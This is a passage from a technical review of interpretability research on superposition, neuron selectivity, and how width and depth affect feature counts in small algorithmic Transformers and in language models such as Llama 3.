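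Their first example outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model's stream has 14 dimensions, one for each feature, but six were enough for essentially the same performance. With eight dimensions, the features for whether a token is "x" and for the running fraction mostly kept their own dimensions. The features for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need to tell apart, disappeared. The features for positions in the list overlapped, as the toy model would predict for features that never occur together.

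The sorting model also compressed well, with nearly perfect accuracy, but it no longer followed the original program exactly. The average cosine similarity between the layer outputs of the compiled and compressed models was only about 0.8. Most of the difference came from the target position, which the compiled model represents with one dimension per possible value and the compressed model seems to represent with a single number. A model can therefore fit into fewer dimensions by dropping features it doesn't need or by using fewer dimensions for those it keeps, and neither requires superposition.

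### Reversing and sorting lists with fewer dimensions

Bereska's team repeated the compression with programs that reverse or sort lists of up to five numbers, each from 1 to 5, and added a ReLU after the expansion step, as in the toy model. They also trained Transformers with matching architectures from scratch. They then applied an autoencoder with 100 latents to the residual stream after the last MLP layer.

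Both the compiled and the trained models had about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions, so its ratio of effective features to dimensions is only about 0.3. As compression removed dimensions, this ratio rose towards 1 and stopped there. With further compression, the number of effective features fell in step with the number of dimensions, and eventually the models failed.

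The paper describes the result as one effective feature per neuron, but the "neurons" here are dimensions of the residual stream. The experiment did not compress or measure the MLP layers' hidden units, so those could be monosemantic or polysemantic.

The counts of 12 and 10 may not be strict minimums either. According to the paper's appendix, the team extracted activations only from compressed models with perfect accuracy. If the falling counts come from those models, a model can reverse lists perfectly with fewer than 12 effective features, perhaps because it uses shorter codes. This is difficult to check because the team did not identify the individual features behind either count.

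### Are the features active too often to share dimensions?

Bereska and colleagues suggest that the ratio stays at or below 1 because the features in these tasks are not sparse. In the toy model, superposition works only when few features are active at once, and the team argues that list operations need consistently active features. They present this as a likely explanation but did not measure how often the features are active.

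A rough calculation gives mixed support. If the five numbers are equally common, the feature "this number is a 3" is active at only a fifth of the positions that hold a number. At that level of sparsity, the toy model of Elhage and colleagues already stored four features in two dimensions. Features for different values of the same variable should be even easier to pack, because only one is active at a time. But every number in the list also has a current position and, in the sorting task, a target position, so features for different variables are constantly active together and would interfere if they shared dimensions.

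The training procedure could also be responsible. The team trained one compression matrix for at most 500 epochs, kept every other weight frozen, and penalised differences from the original activations 100 times as heavily as differences from the original answers. A model that fails under these conditions might succeed with a better matrix, or if its other weights could also change. The Transformers trained from scratch had no such restrictions and gave the same counts, so this explanation is less likely, though still possible.

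One way to test the sparsity explanation is to keep the program the same but enlarge the range from 5 numbers to, say, 50. This would make every number rarer while keeping their shares equal. Making only some numbers rare would work less well, because their shares would shrink and F would fall even if the model packed them more tightly. If sparsity is the main obstacle, the ratio should be able to rise above 1 with the larger range.

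### How much the count depends on the autoencoder

Shi and colleagues point out that the analyst chooses the number of latents, which is distinct from the unknown number of features. An autoencoder with too many latents may split one feature into several, and one with too few may merge them. The table shows how this would affect the earlier example.

| What the autoencoder finds | Shares | F | Ratio, three dimensions | Ratio, two dimensions |
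|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four original features | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.56 | 0.85 | 1.28 |
| The largest feature split in half | 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 4.16 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| The three small features merged | 0.7, 0.3 | 1.84 | 0.61 | 0.92 |

In both layers, the choice between splitting and merging decides whether the ratio is above or below 1.

Real autoencoders make similar errors. *Position* (2025) reports that allowing more active latents than there are active features can produce near-duplicates. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds that allowing too few makes the autoencoder mix even slightly correlated features. A good reconstruction doesn't show which count is right because, as *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains, many different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations.

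The penalty also distorts the shares. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that a penalty of this type pushes every active latent towards zero. For a single feature of strength v, whose learned direction has length 1, the loss is (v − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = v − λ/2. With λ = 0.1, features of strength 1 and 0.1 come out as 0.95 and 0.05. If both are active equally often, the weaker one's share falls from 9% to 5%.

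Bereska's team checked how much these settings matter on a network with 64 neurons. They varied the number of latents from half to 16 times the number of neurons. As they added latents, the count levelled off when λ was 0.1 or higher, although λ = 10 suppressed the features entirely. With λ = 0.01, the count kept growing.

The reversal and sorting experiments used λ = 0.1 and 100 latents at every width. This gives about two latents per dimension in the 45-dimensional model and eight per dimension in a 12-dimensional one. The extra latents would be more likely to inflate the count in narrow models than to reduce it, so they can't explain why the ratio never exceeds 1. A penalty λ that is too strong for these models could explain it. The check on a different network doesn't rule this out, but repeating the measurement with several values of λ would be a simple test.

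### Parity networks with 16 to 128 neurons

The 64-neuron network came from experiments on MLPs with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention. Each input has 12 bits in three groups of four, and three control bits that select one group. The network must output 1 if the selected group contains an odd number of ones. If the selected group is 1011, for example, the answer is 1, whatever the other eight bits are.

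The team trained networks with 16, 32, 64 and 128 neurons, and varied the amount of dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the neurons at each training step. This makes each neuron less reliable, which limits how much the layer can represent. As dropout increased from 0 to 90%, the number of effective features fell steadily, by up to half. The decline was sharper in narrow networks than in wide ones.

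This is surprising at first, because Marshall and Kirchner had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. A network can protect a feature against dropout by spreading it over several neurons, so each neuron helps represent more features. Bereska and colleagues propose that these extra copies take up room in the layer. If every feature needed the equivalent of four neurons, a layer of 64 neurons would have room for only 16 features. On this account, neurons become more polysemantic while the layer represents fewer features, which is the opposite of superposition.

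However, accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so some of the missing features may be ones the network failed to learn rather than ones displaced by copies. Comparisons between widths are also less reliable than comparisons at a single width, because the autoencoder typically had four latents per neuron, which meant 64 latents for the narrowest network and 512 for the widest.

### Effective features during grokking

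The number of effective features, F, can change even when the width stays the same. Bereska's team trained an attention-free network with 48 GELU neurons to add modulo 53. They trained it on 40% of the pairs and measured F at 100 points along the way. F dropped sharply when the network began to answer new pairs correctly. They interpret this to mean that memorising separate answers takes many features in superposition, whereas the general rule takes fewer.

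They also compared F with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a model's complexity from how freely its weights can change without raising the loss. The two had a correlation of 0.91, but any two quantities that decline over training tend to correlate. The difference in timing is more informative. After an initial rise, the learning coefficient declined smoothly, while F fell abruptly at the transition. All of these results come from one random initialisation, so other runs might look different.

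Schiffman's Transformers, which also add modulo 53, began to use more dimensions long after they had generalised, if weight decay continued. This is consistent with the drop in F, which happens earlier and comes from a different measure. Experiments on width should therefore compare models at the same stage of learning. Otherwise, a narrow model that generalises late could appear to have more features only because it is still memorising.

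### MLP width and single neurons

None of these experiments shows whether narrowing an MLP makes its neurons more or less selective. Testing this would require training the same algorithmic Transformer at different MLP widths and recording the share of inputs on which each neuron fires. The literature search for this report found no published experiment that does this, though one may exist. The closest studies measure other properties of the neurons.

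McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and one-layer Transformers to add modulo 59, with between 512 and about 16,000 neurons. Neurons in the narrower networks were less specialised in one frequency. More of them combined their main wave with a weaker wave at another frequency, so a single sine wave fitted the neurons' inputs less well.

The neurons that responded to purer waves weren't necessarily more selective, because a neuron that responds to a pure wave and has no bias fires on about half of all pairs, whatever the wave's frequency. It is also unclear whether a shortage of neurons made the narrower networks mix waves, since even the smallest had 512 neurons. In the other model that adds modulo 59, described earlier, a secondary wave helps when the main one is weak.

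*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* includes much narrower networks, with as few as 16 neurons and again no attention. On addition modulo 97, networks with 128 neurons or fewer never became nearly perfect. Those with 192 or more exceeded 99% accuracy in all three runs, although networks built with random phases reach only about 94% with 192 neurons. At every width, the clearly periodic neurons kept the same relation between their input and output phases, so the narrow networks did not switch to a different kind of neuron.

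The shape of the waves did change with width. The average fraction of a neuron's input weights close to either the high or the low level of a square wave rose from about 0.48 with 16 neurons to 0.65 with 96, and stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 in wider networks. Square waves make a neuron fire on fewer pairs than cosines do, so neurons may become somewhat more selective as width increases, but the study did not measure this directly.

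*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves how many neurons are enough for complete specialisation in idealised networks with one hidden layer that add k numbers modulo a prime p. With at least 2^(2k−1) × (p − 1)/2 neurons, each neuron uses only one frequency. For two numbers this is 4(p − 1) neurons, as in the theorem described earlier, and each additional number quadruples the requirement. A network trained to add four numbers modulo 47, with the 2,944 neurons that the formula requires, learned neurons with almost pure frequencies. According to the paper, the bound may not be the tightest possible, so narrower networks might specialise just as well.

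On other tasks, the effect of width may depend on the training method. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (2024) describes a study by Park of networks that classify handwritten digits. Increasing the number of hidden units from about 300 to 600 made the units more selective for particular digits when Park used the optimisers Adam or Adagrad. With stochastic gradient descent, a simpler optimiser, the effect was mixed.

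Any such sweep must also account for neurons that the model doesn't use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which varies the MLP width and activation sparsity of small language models, counts a neuron as dead if it fires less than once per million opportunities. In the configuration chosen for further experiments, 3.5% of neurons were dead. Such neurons would look extremely selective, and including them in an average could make a wide layer seem more specialised than it is. Neurons that fire but barely affect the output are also a problem. Most neurons in the 2-SAT model barely affect the answer, so its layer could lose most of its width without the remaining neurons having to change.

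## What does adding layers change?

An extra layer lets a Transformer build on the results of earlier layers, which can greatly reduce the number of neurons it needs. In the 2-SAT model, for example, the first block assembles the clauses and the second tests assignments against them. A model could also spread a single feature over neurons in several layers, but it is much less clear that this reduces the number needed. Comparing models of different depths requires care because each added layer also adds neurons, so a deeper model may do better only because it is larger.

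### A two-step lookup

In one task, the input is a list of n numbers, each from 1 to n, and the model must take the first number, go to that place in the list, and check whether the number there is 1. For the list 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, the first number is 4 and the fourth number is 1, so the answer is yes. If φ(i) is the number in place i, the question is whether φ(φ(1)) = 1. Researchers call this function composition because it applies φ to its own output.

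For simplicity, suppose the first number is between 2 and n and all the others are 1 or 2. A two-layer Transformer can then do one lookup per layer. Attention in the first layer copies the first number to the final position. The second layer uses that number in its query to attend to the position it specifies and copy the number there, b. A single neuron, ReLU(1.5 − b), then completes the task for a list of any length.

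In a one-layer Transformer, the final position has to form its query before it has any information about the first number. Attention can still bring information about every place to the final position and leave the choice to the MLP. The obvious design has one neuron for each place i from 2 to n:

ReLU([the first number is i] + [the number in place i is 1] − 1),

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. For the list 4, 2, 1, 1, 2, the neurons give:

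| Place | The first number is this place | The number here is 1 | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 1,001 numbers, this design needs 1,000 neurons, and each fires on one input in 2,000. The two-layer design needs one neuron, which fires on half of all inputs. Depth can therefore change both how many neurons the model needs and how selective they are.

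### Why one layer needs many neurons

A better one-layer design might use fewer neurons, but *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (Kozachinskiy, 2024) proves that no one-layer Transformer can solve the task for every n if its embedding dimension and number of ReLU neurons are both n^o(1). Quantities of this kind grow more slowly than any positive power of n, as log n does.

The model in the theorem has one attention head and gives its answer at a single position, whose starting vector is the same for every input. Its numbers can have infinite precision. The result holds for every choice of weights, so better training cannot change it.

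The proof uses the same simplified lists. Attention computes a weighted average, so the vector that reaches the final position has the form

(x + y) / (p + q),

where x and p depend only on the first number, and y and q only on the rest of the list. If the embedding dimension is d, then y and q together contain d + 1 numbers, and the rest of the list can affect the answer only through them.

Once the rest of the list is fixed, the model answers yes or no for each of the n − 1 possible first numbers. Every possible pattern of answers is correct for some list, so changing those d + 1 numbers must be enough to produce all 2^(n−1) patterns. With n = 5, there are four possible first numbers and 2⁴ = 16 patterns.

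The VC dimension of a family of rules is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every pattern of yes and no. Here it must be at least n − 1. But by an older theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum, it is at most a polynomial in the number of adjustable values and the number of arithmetic steps that each answer takes. If d and the number of neurons were both n^o(1), the VC dimension would be too, and for long lists it would fall below n − 1, which is a contradiction.

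The limit on neurons is essential because, with infinite precision, attention could pack the whole list into the digits of one number, and a large enough MLP could unpack it and compute anything. The limit on the embedding dimension seems less important, because k neurons depend on only k weighted sums of the incoming vector. The same argument should work with k in place of d, so a wider residual stream would not remove the need for more neurons.

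The theorem describes growth, so it does not say whether 512 neurons are enough for a list of 100 numbers. It also does not show that training finds the two-layer solution, or that a trained one-layer model would have the selective neurons in the table. And not every task that compares distant positions needs depth. Kozachinskiy proves the same limit for checking whether two numbers in a list add up to zero, but shows that one layer with a fixed number of neurons can recognise palindromes. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the digits read from the front, and b₁, b₂ and so on are those read from the back, attention can compute a number proportional to

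(a₁ − b₁) + (a₂ − b₂)/10 + (a₃ − b₃)/100 + …

For digits that are 0 or 1, this is zero only if every pair matches. However, longer inputs need more decimal places of precision.

### Adding numbers with one, two and three layers

Ordinary addition also has steps that depend on earlier ones. The model has to add the digits in each column and then handle the carries, which can pass through several columns. In 555 + 448 = 1003, the carry from the units passes through the tens and hundreds because the digits in each of those columns add up to 9.

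Kruthoff (2024) in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers* trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to three digits, with 128 neurons in each MLP. None of the one-layer models reached perfect accuracy, but all six two-layer models did. In the two-layer models, the first layer adds the digits in each column and separates totals of 10 or more from smaller totals. Attention in the second layer then determines which answer digits need a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it.

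The evidence for the last step is strong. With the final MLP ablated, the models still got at least 90% of answer digits right on sums without carries. On digits that needed a carried 1, accuracy fell to 14% or less, and almost every wrong digit was 1 too low.

Kruthoff also found about 86 neurons in one model's final MLP that were more active on sums with carries. Ablating them removed the model's ability to carry but did not affect its performance on other sums. These neurons make up two-thirds of the layer, so carrying does not depend on only a few specialised neurons, although ablating a smaller group might have the same effect. Three-layer models used the same method as two-layer models.

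*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) describes 46 models trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. These models write the answer from left to right, so they have to resolve any carry into the first digit before writing anything. The table compares models with three attention heads per layer, each tested on a million questions. The two six-digit models began with weights from an addition model and had the same random seed and number of training steps.

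| Task | Layers | Addition failures per million | Subtraction failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-digit addition | 1 | 12,621 | – |
| Five-digit addition | 2 | 0 | – |
| Six-digit addition and subtraction | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Six-digit addition and subtraction | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Adding a second layer made a large difference on addition. A one-layer model can handle a carry from the neighbouring column but fails when the carry travels further, and gives 901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001. Quirke's team tried using four or five heads in the single layer and training on more examples with long carries, but neither reduced the loss. Adding a second layer did not help either when each layer had only two heads.

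The third layer made no clear difference to accuracy, since the difference between 5 and 3 failures could easily be due to chance. The three-layer model still used its extra layer. It relied on 35 MLPs, counting each one separately at each token position, while the two-layer model relied on 21. The number of active parts can therefore rise with depth even when the task does not require it.

Quirke and colleagues report that their accurate models label each column by its total. A total of 10 or more means a carry, 8 or less means no carry, and 9 is uncertain because it produces a carry only if the column to its right does. In 555 + 448, the hundreds and tens are uncertain and the units produce a carry, so the answer starts with 1. MLPs in the last layer combine the resolved carry with each column's own total. When the team changed only the deciding carry inside a model, only the answer digit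 that depended on it changed.

A model doesn't need more layers to carry across more digits. Two-layer addition models failed at most three times per million for every length up to 13 digits, though one 14-digit model failed 199 times. Attention can use information from many columns at once, so the carry doesn't have to move one column per layer. Generating the answer one token at a time also gives the model extra steps of computation. In subtraction, for example, the models output a plus or minus sign, then use it to determine which number to subtract from which.

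The one-layer failures probably reflect the limits of training rather than of what one layer can represent. For the hundreds digit of 555 + 448, attention could add the hundreds column, a tenth of the tens column and a hundredth of the units column, which gives 9 + 0.9 + 0.13 = 10.03. Rounding down and keeping the last digit gives the correct digit, 0. About 40 ReLU neurons could do this rounding for any column, with two for each whole number from 1 to 19. But 555 + 444 gives 9.99, which must round down to 9, and with five-digit numbers, totals that need different digits can differ by only 0.0001. Separating them would take neurons with extremely steep slopes, which are probably hard for training to find.

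Random initialisation can also matter more than depth. Only two of the seven models trained on subtraction alone had fewer than ten failures per million. Two six-digit subtraction models differed only in their random seed, but one failed 2 times and the other 3,889 times.

The study also reports that many parts of the mixed models are polysemantic across addition and subtraction. In one model, 48 parts came from an addition model. After training, 42 of them took part in addition and 40 in subtraction with a positive answer. However, each part is an attention head or a whole MLP at one position, so these counts do not show whether single neurons are polysemantic.

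### When an extra head can replace a layer

On a very small task, a second head in the same layer can do as well as a second layer. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a symbolic version of sentences such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The input contains two different names followed by a repeat of one, and the model has to output the name that appears only once.

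These models have no MLP, so they have no ReLU neurons. The one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, while the one with two heads was always right. If A is the direction for the correct name and B is the direction for the repeated one, the first head contributes roughly A + B and the second roughly A − B. B cancels when these are added, leaving roughly 2A.

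A model with two layers and one head per layer performed about as well but used a different mechanism. The repeated name's position collects information in the first layer, and the final position reads it in the second. When Adhikari removed the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's queries, accuracy fell by about 100%. Removing it from the input to the values lowered accuracy by about 93%. The second layer therefore depends on the first rather than acting only as a second head in parallel.

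The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the heads in the two-layer model had eight dimensions and those in the two-head model had four. Every training batch also contained all 60 possible inputs, so perfect accuracy does not show that a model can generalise to unseen inputs. A few extra heads should not be enough for a one-layer model to solve the long lookup task, since each head adds only d + 1 numbers through which the list can affect the answer.

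### How many neurons fire in each layer

None of these studies measured how selective single neurons are at different depths. The closest evidence comes from language models. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (Wild and Anderson, 2024) reports how many neurons fired in a trained six-layer model with 32,768 ReLU neurons per layer. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

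| Layer | Neurons that fire on an average token | Neurons that fire at least once in 8,192 tokens | Average share of tokens on which those neurons fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 9% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 9% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3% |

The first and last layers look similar on a single token, but across many tokens the first layer uses a small set of neurons often, while the last uses almost all of its neurons, each only rarely. Measured by how rarely each neuron is used, neurons in later layers are about ten times as selective as those in the first.

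Wild and Anderson then varied the model's width and depth. In wider layers, a smaller share of neurons fired on each token. Across models with 6, 10 and 14 layers of 16,384 neurons each, the share that fired per token showed no clear trend. The share that fired at least once in 8,192 tokens tended to rise with depth, perhaps because most of the added layers behaved like the later layers of the six-layer model.

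A layer may have no spare capacity even when some of its neurons are unused. The team cut each layer to the number of neurons it had used, then retrained the model. The smaller model performed substantially worse, and its first layer again left more than 80% of its neurons unused.

Later studies don't settle the effect of depth. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) found that an input activated, on average, more than 40% of the neurons in its smallest Transformer and only about 15% in a larger one, but it compared overall size rather than the number of layers. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which trained models with a penalty on activations, the first two layers were the least active and activity peaked in the first half of the network. In Wild and Anderson's model, the last two layers had the fewest active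 neurons per token. The pattern across layers therefore seems to depend on how the model was trained, and the comparison of 6, 10 and 14 layers is still the most direct evidence on depth.

### Features that span several layers

Counting features layer by layer works well if each feature belongs to one layer. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) assumes this in its definition of computing in superposition, which compares the number of neurons in a layer with the number of features it computes from the previous layer's features. For example, one layer might compute the AND of several pairs of inputs, and the next might compute whether any of those ANDs is true.

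Features in the residual stream are harder to assign to a layer, because whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. Suppose the first layer adds two features and the next two layers add one each. Counting the features after each layer would give 2, 3 and 4, which sum to 9, although the layers added only 4.

Counting features separately in each layer can also miss some. Suppose a neuron in one layer outputs f₁ + f₂, a neuron in the next outputs f₁ − f₂, and both outputs are positive. Neither output alone determines f₁, but half their sum equals it. This doesn't reduce the number of neurons, since the model still uses two for two features.

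One way to avoid double counting is to train a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder except that each latent can cover several layers. Shi and colleagues describe a report by Lindsey and others in which a crosscoder reconstructed the activations of an 18-layer model better than separate autoencoders with the same total number of latents. Many of its latents spanned most of the layers, and their directions changed gradually from one layer to the next. This could mean that several layers form a feature together, or that one layer forms it and later layers amplify it.

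*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (2024) compares two models that should have the same capacity, although one has half as many neurons. If the number of features grew in proportion to the number of neurons, the smaller model would represent fewer features than the larger one. For features spread over layers to make up the difference, their number would have to grow faster than the number of neurons. The note does not show that this happens in trained models.

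Shi and colleagues found no published limit on how many features a model can hold across layers. Adding up the layers' widths does not give one, because later activations depend on earlier ones and a later layer usually has access only to the current residual stream, not to every earlier neuron. Capacity may also depend on how neurons are divided among layers. If a layer could compute as many features as the square of its number of neurons, as the theorems on computation in superposition roughly suggest, one layer of 100 neurons could compute 10,000 features, while two layers of 50 could compute only 5,000 in total.

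When a feature of an algorithmic task is known, an analyst can check directly whether information about it is spread over two layers by fitting the feature to each layer's activations separately and then to both together. The information is spread over both layers if only the joint fit succeeds. Intervening on both layers can then test whether the model actually combines it.

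## Do neurons in language models specialise in the same way?

Some neurons in language models specialise in ways that resemble those in small algorithmic models. The resemblance is closest in arithmetic, and researchers disagree about how common such neurons are elsewhere. The comparison is difficult because language models handle many tasks at once, the text they process contains extremely rare features, and their neurons usually have a more complicated activation function than ReLU.

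### A bag of heuristics

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, build on a finding by Nikankin and others that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a sparse set of MLP neurons that respond to simple patterns in the operands (the numbers to combine) or the result. A neuron may respond when a number lies in a certain range, leaves a certain remainder or has a certain digit pattern. Others respond when the two operands are identical, or raise the logits of a small set of answers to a division. One neuron can follow several of these rules.

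Each rule fits many answers, but together the rules can pick out one. Suppose that, for 47 + 36, one neuron raises the logits of answers from 75 to 90, a second does so for answers that leave remainder 3 when divided by 5, and a third for odd answers. Only 83 has its logit raised by all three.

Some of the neurons that implement these heuristics may also follow waves like those in modular addition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Feucht and others, who found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that perform base-10 addition. The neurons fall into groups that correspond to waves of different periods, and the model also uses them for questions about months, weekdays and hours. A neuron that follows a wave of period 5 is most active when the result has one particular remainder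 after division by 5, so a search for heuristics would probably label it a remainder detector. A neuron that follows a wave with a very long period would look like a range detector.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Naganna's team tested whether arithmetic neurons keep their role when the same problem appears as a symbolic expression, a word problem or Python code. They used three Llama-3 models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The format affected accuracy. On 2,520 multiplication problems, the largest model got 97% right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words.

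For each format and operation, the team took 100 problems that the model answered correctly. They first used a quick estimate from gradients to narrow each layer to 2,000 candidate neurons. They then replaced one candidate's activation at a time with its activation on a different problem, and ranked the candidates by the effect on the answer's probability. Finally, they kept the neurons that ranked among the top k of their layer in all three formats. The three lists overlapped most when k was between about 50 and 100, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

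In the largest model, setting this shared group to its mean activations quickly destroyed performance, while doing the same to a random group of the same size had little effect. The team also kept the shared group and ablated all other neurons from layer 16 onwards. For addition and subtraction, performance approached the full model's when k was between about 100 and 500, and for multiplication and division it rose more gradually. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons are enough only for the last part of the calculation.

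The next experiment used problems that the model solved in one format but not in another. The team copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With k at about 50, this corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost no errors.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. The experiment shows that these neurons' outputs have much the same effect in different formats. But the successful run has already computed the answer, so copying its late activations may just copy the answer. That would correct the error without explaining why the neurons received the wrong input.

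The evidence that each neuron keeps its own role is weaker. For each format, the team separately labelled the shared neurons with families of heuristics, such as "result in a range". On average, only 30.6% of these neurons had exactly the same labels in all three formats, with 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations.

This test is strict because a neuron can have several labels. A neuron with labels A, B and C in two formats but only A and B in the third would fail. A more lenient measure divides the number of labels common to all three formats by the number that appear in any of them. The neuron in the example would score 0.67, and the real neurons averaged 0.64. Most of these neurons therefore seem to keep part of their role when the format changes, but fewer than a third keep all of it.

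### Groups of neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found a different organisation in Llama 3 8B, with groups of neurons that each affect mainly the units, tens or hundreds digit of the answer. The model treats a number such as 347 as a single token, so these groups exist even though its input doesn't separate the digits.

To find the groups, they gave the model 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers without carries. They scored each neuron by how well its activation separated problems with different digits in one position. A neuron in the units group, for example, should respond similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211, because both require 7 + 1 in the units.

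They then ran the model on one problem but replaced the activations of one group of neurons with those from a second problem. For example, if the first problem is 347 + 231 = 578 and the second is 261 + 512 = 773, swapping only the units group should change the answer from 578 to 573. The table shows how often a swap produced exactly the expected answer, over 200 pairs of problems.

| Group swapped | Llama 3 8B, addition | Llama 3 8B, subtraction | Llama 3 70B, addition |
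|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 51% | 49% | 24% |
| Tens | 33% | 19.5% | 15% |
| Hundreds | 68.5% | 51% | 33.5% |

The effects are fairly but not completely specific. In the smaller model, swapping the units group during addition raised the probability of the expected answer by 31 percentage points. The probability of an answer that took both its tens and its units from the second problem also rose, by 11 points. The rates may be slightly optimistic, because they use whichever of seven selection thresholds worked best for each group.

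These groups are also very large, with an average of 60.3% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belonging to one of the addition groups. The experiment shows that different sets of neurons handle different digits, but not that only a few narrow neurons are involved. Baeumel and colleagues also compared the 100 highest-scoring neurons for addition with those for subtraction, and found that they overlapped by 9% to 20%, depending on the digit. This overlap is low, but higher than the less than 1% expected for two random sets of 100 from a layer of 14,336 neurons.

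### Small circuits made of neurons

Outside arithmetic, many researchers switched from analysing neurons to using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they expected each behaviour to depend on too many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The team scored each neuron's influence on the difference between the two verbs' logits, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set the rest to their mean activations, and checked the result on 40 new pairs. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice, and about 200 reproduced its preference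 almost perfectly. These neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made from SAE features.

Two changes explain the difference from earlier results. The first was to use the activations of the MLP's hidden units, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, a vector in the residual stream with no privileged basis. The second change was a better way of estimating each neuron's influence, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

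Arora and colleagues show that a neuron-level explanation of one behaviour can be short, but the neurons in it may not be monosemantic. A neuron that helps with verb agreement might also respond to chemistry or French, and sentences about parents and athletes would not reveal this. In modular addition, an analyst can avoid this problem by checking every input. Small circuits do not rule out superposition either. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with L⁴ loss in which each feature relied on only a few neurons.

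Shilov and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a task in advance. For each of ten million passages of text, they found the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that most influenced the next word. They then searched for groups of neurons that were influential together unusually often, and tested the groups on ten million new passages. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction substantially, but removing the other neurons in the same layers changed the prediction little.

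One successful group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". The team tested it on 8,000 passages that end in "an", using KL divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change and is 0 when they stay the same. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Removing all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those six layers gave only 0.053. The ten were the six in the group and four that matter for a wide range of text.

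Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so an analyst who ablated neurons one at a time would have missed the whole group.

So far, such groups explain only a small part of the model's behaviour. For 10.3% of the new passages, Shilov and colleagues found a group of up to 128 neurons that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. The share fell to 3.3% when the group had to account for the contributions of at least 12 of the model's 32 layers. The remaining passages may depend on larger groups, or the search may have missed small ones because it covered only the five most influential neurons per layer in each passage.

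### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, the interpretability company where Shilov and colleagues also work, made a much broader claim in his essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" (15 October 2026). He argues that researchers have misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons have one recognisable meaning. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's central estimate, which comes from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B. In that audit, about 90% of "neuron poles" had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

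A pole is probably one of the two signs that a neuron's activation can take. Models such as Qwen and Llama use gated neurons, which calculate two weighted sums of the input, g and u, and output

SiLU(g) × u,

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. With g = 3 and u = 2, the output is 5.7. With g = 3 and u = −2, it is −5.7, and the neuron writes the opposite vector to the residual stream. If g is −3, the output is close to zero for either value of u. A gated neuron can therefore have two separate jobs, one for each sign, which a ReLU neuron cannot. It is also rarely silent in the strict sense, so any measure of its selectivity needs a threshold above zero.

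If this reading of "pole" is right, 90% of poles could have one main job while only 80% of neurons have one main job at each pole. This would happen if the other 10% of poles all belonged to different neurons. Many of the 80% could still have two jobs in total, one at each pole.

Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains others that branch off from it. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired on "pr" and on strings of seemingly random characters in web addresses, which he decoded and found to contain words with "pr".

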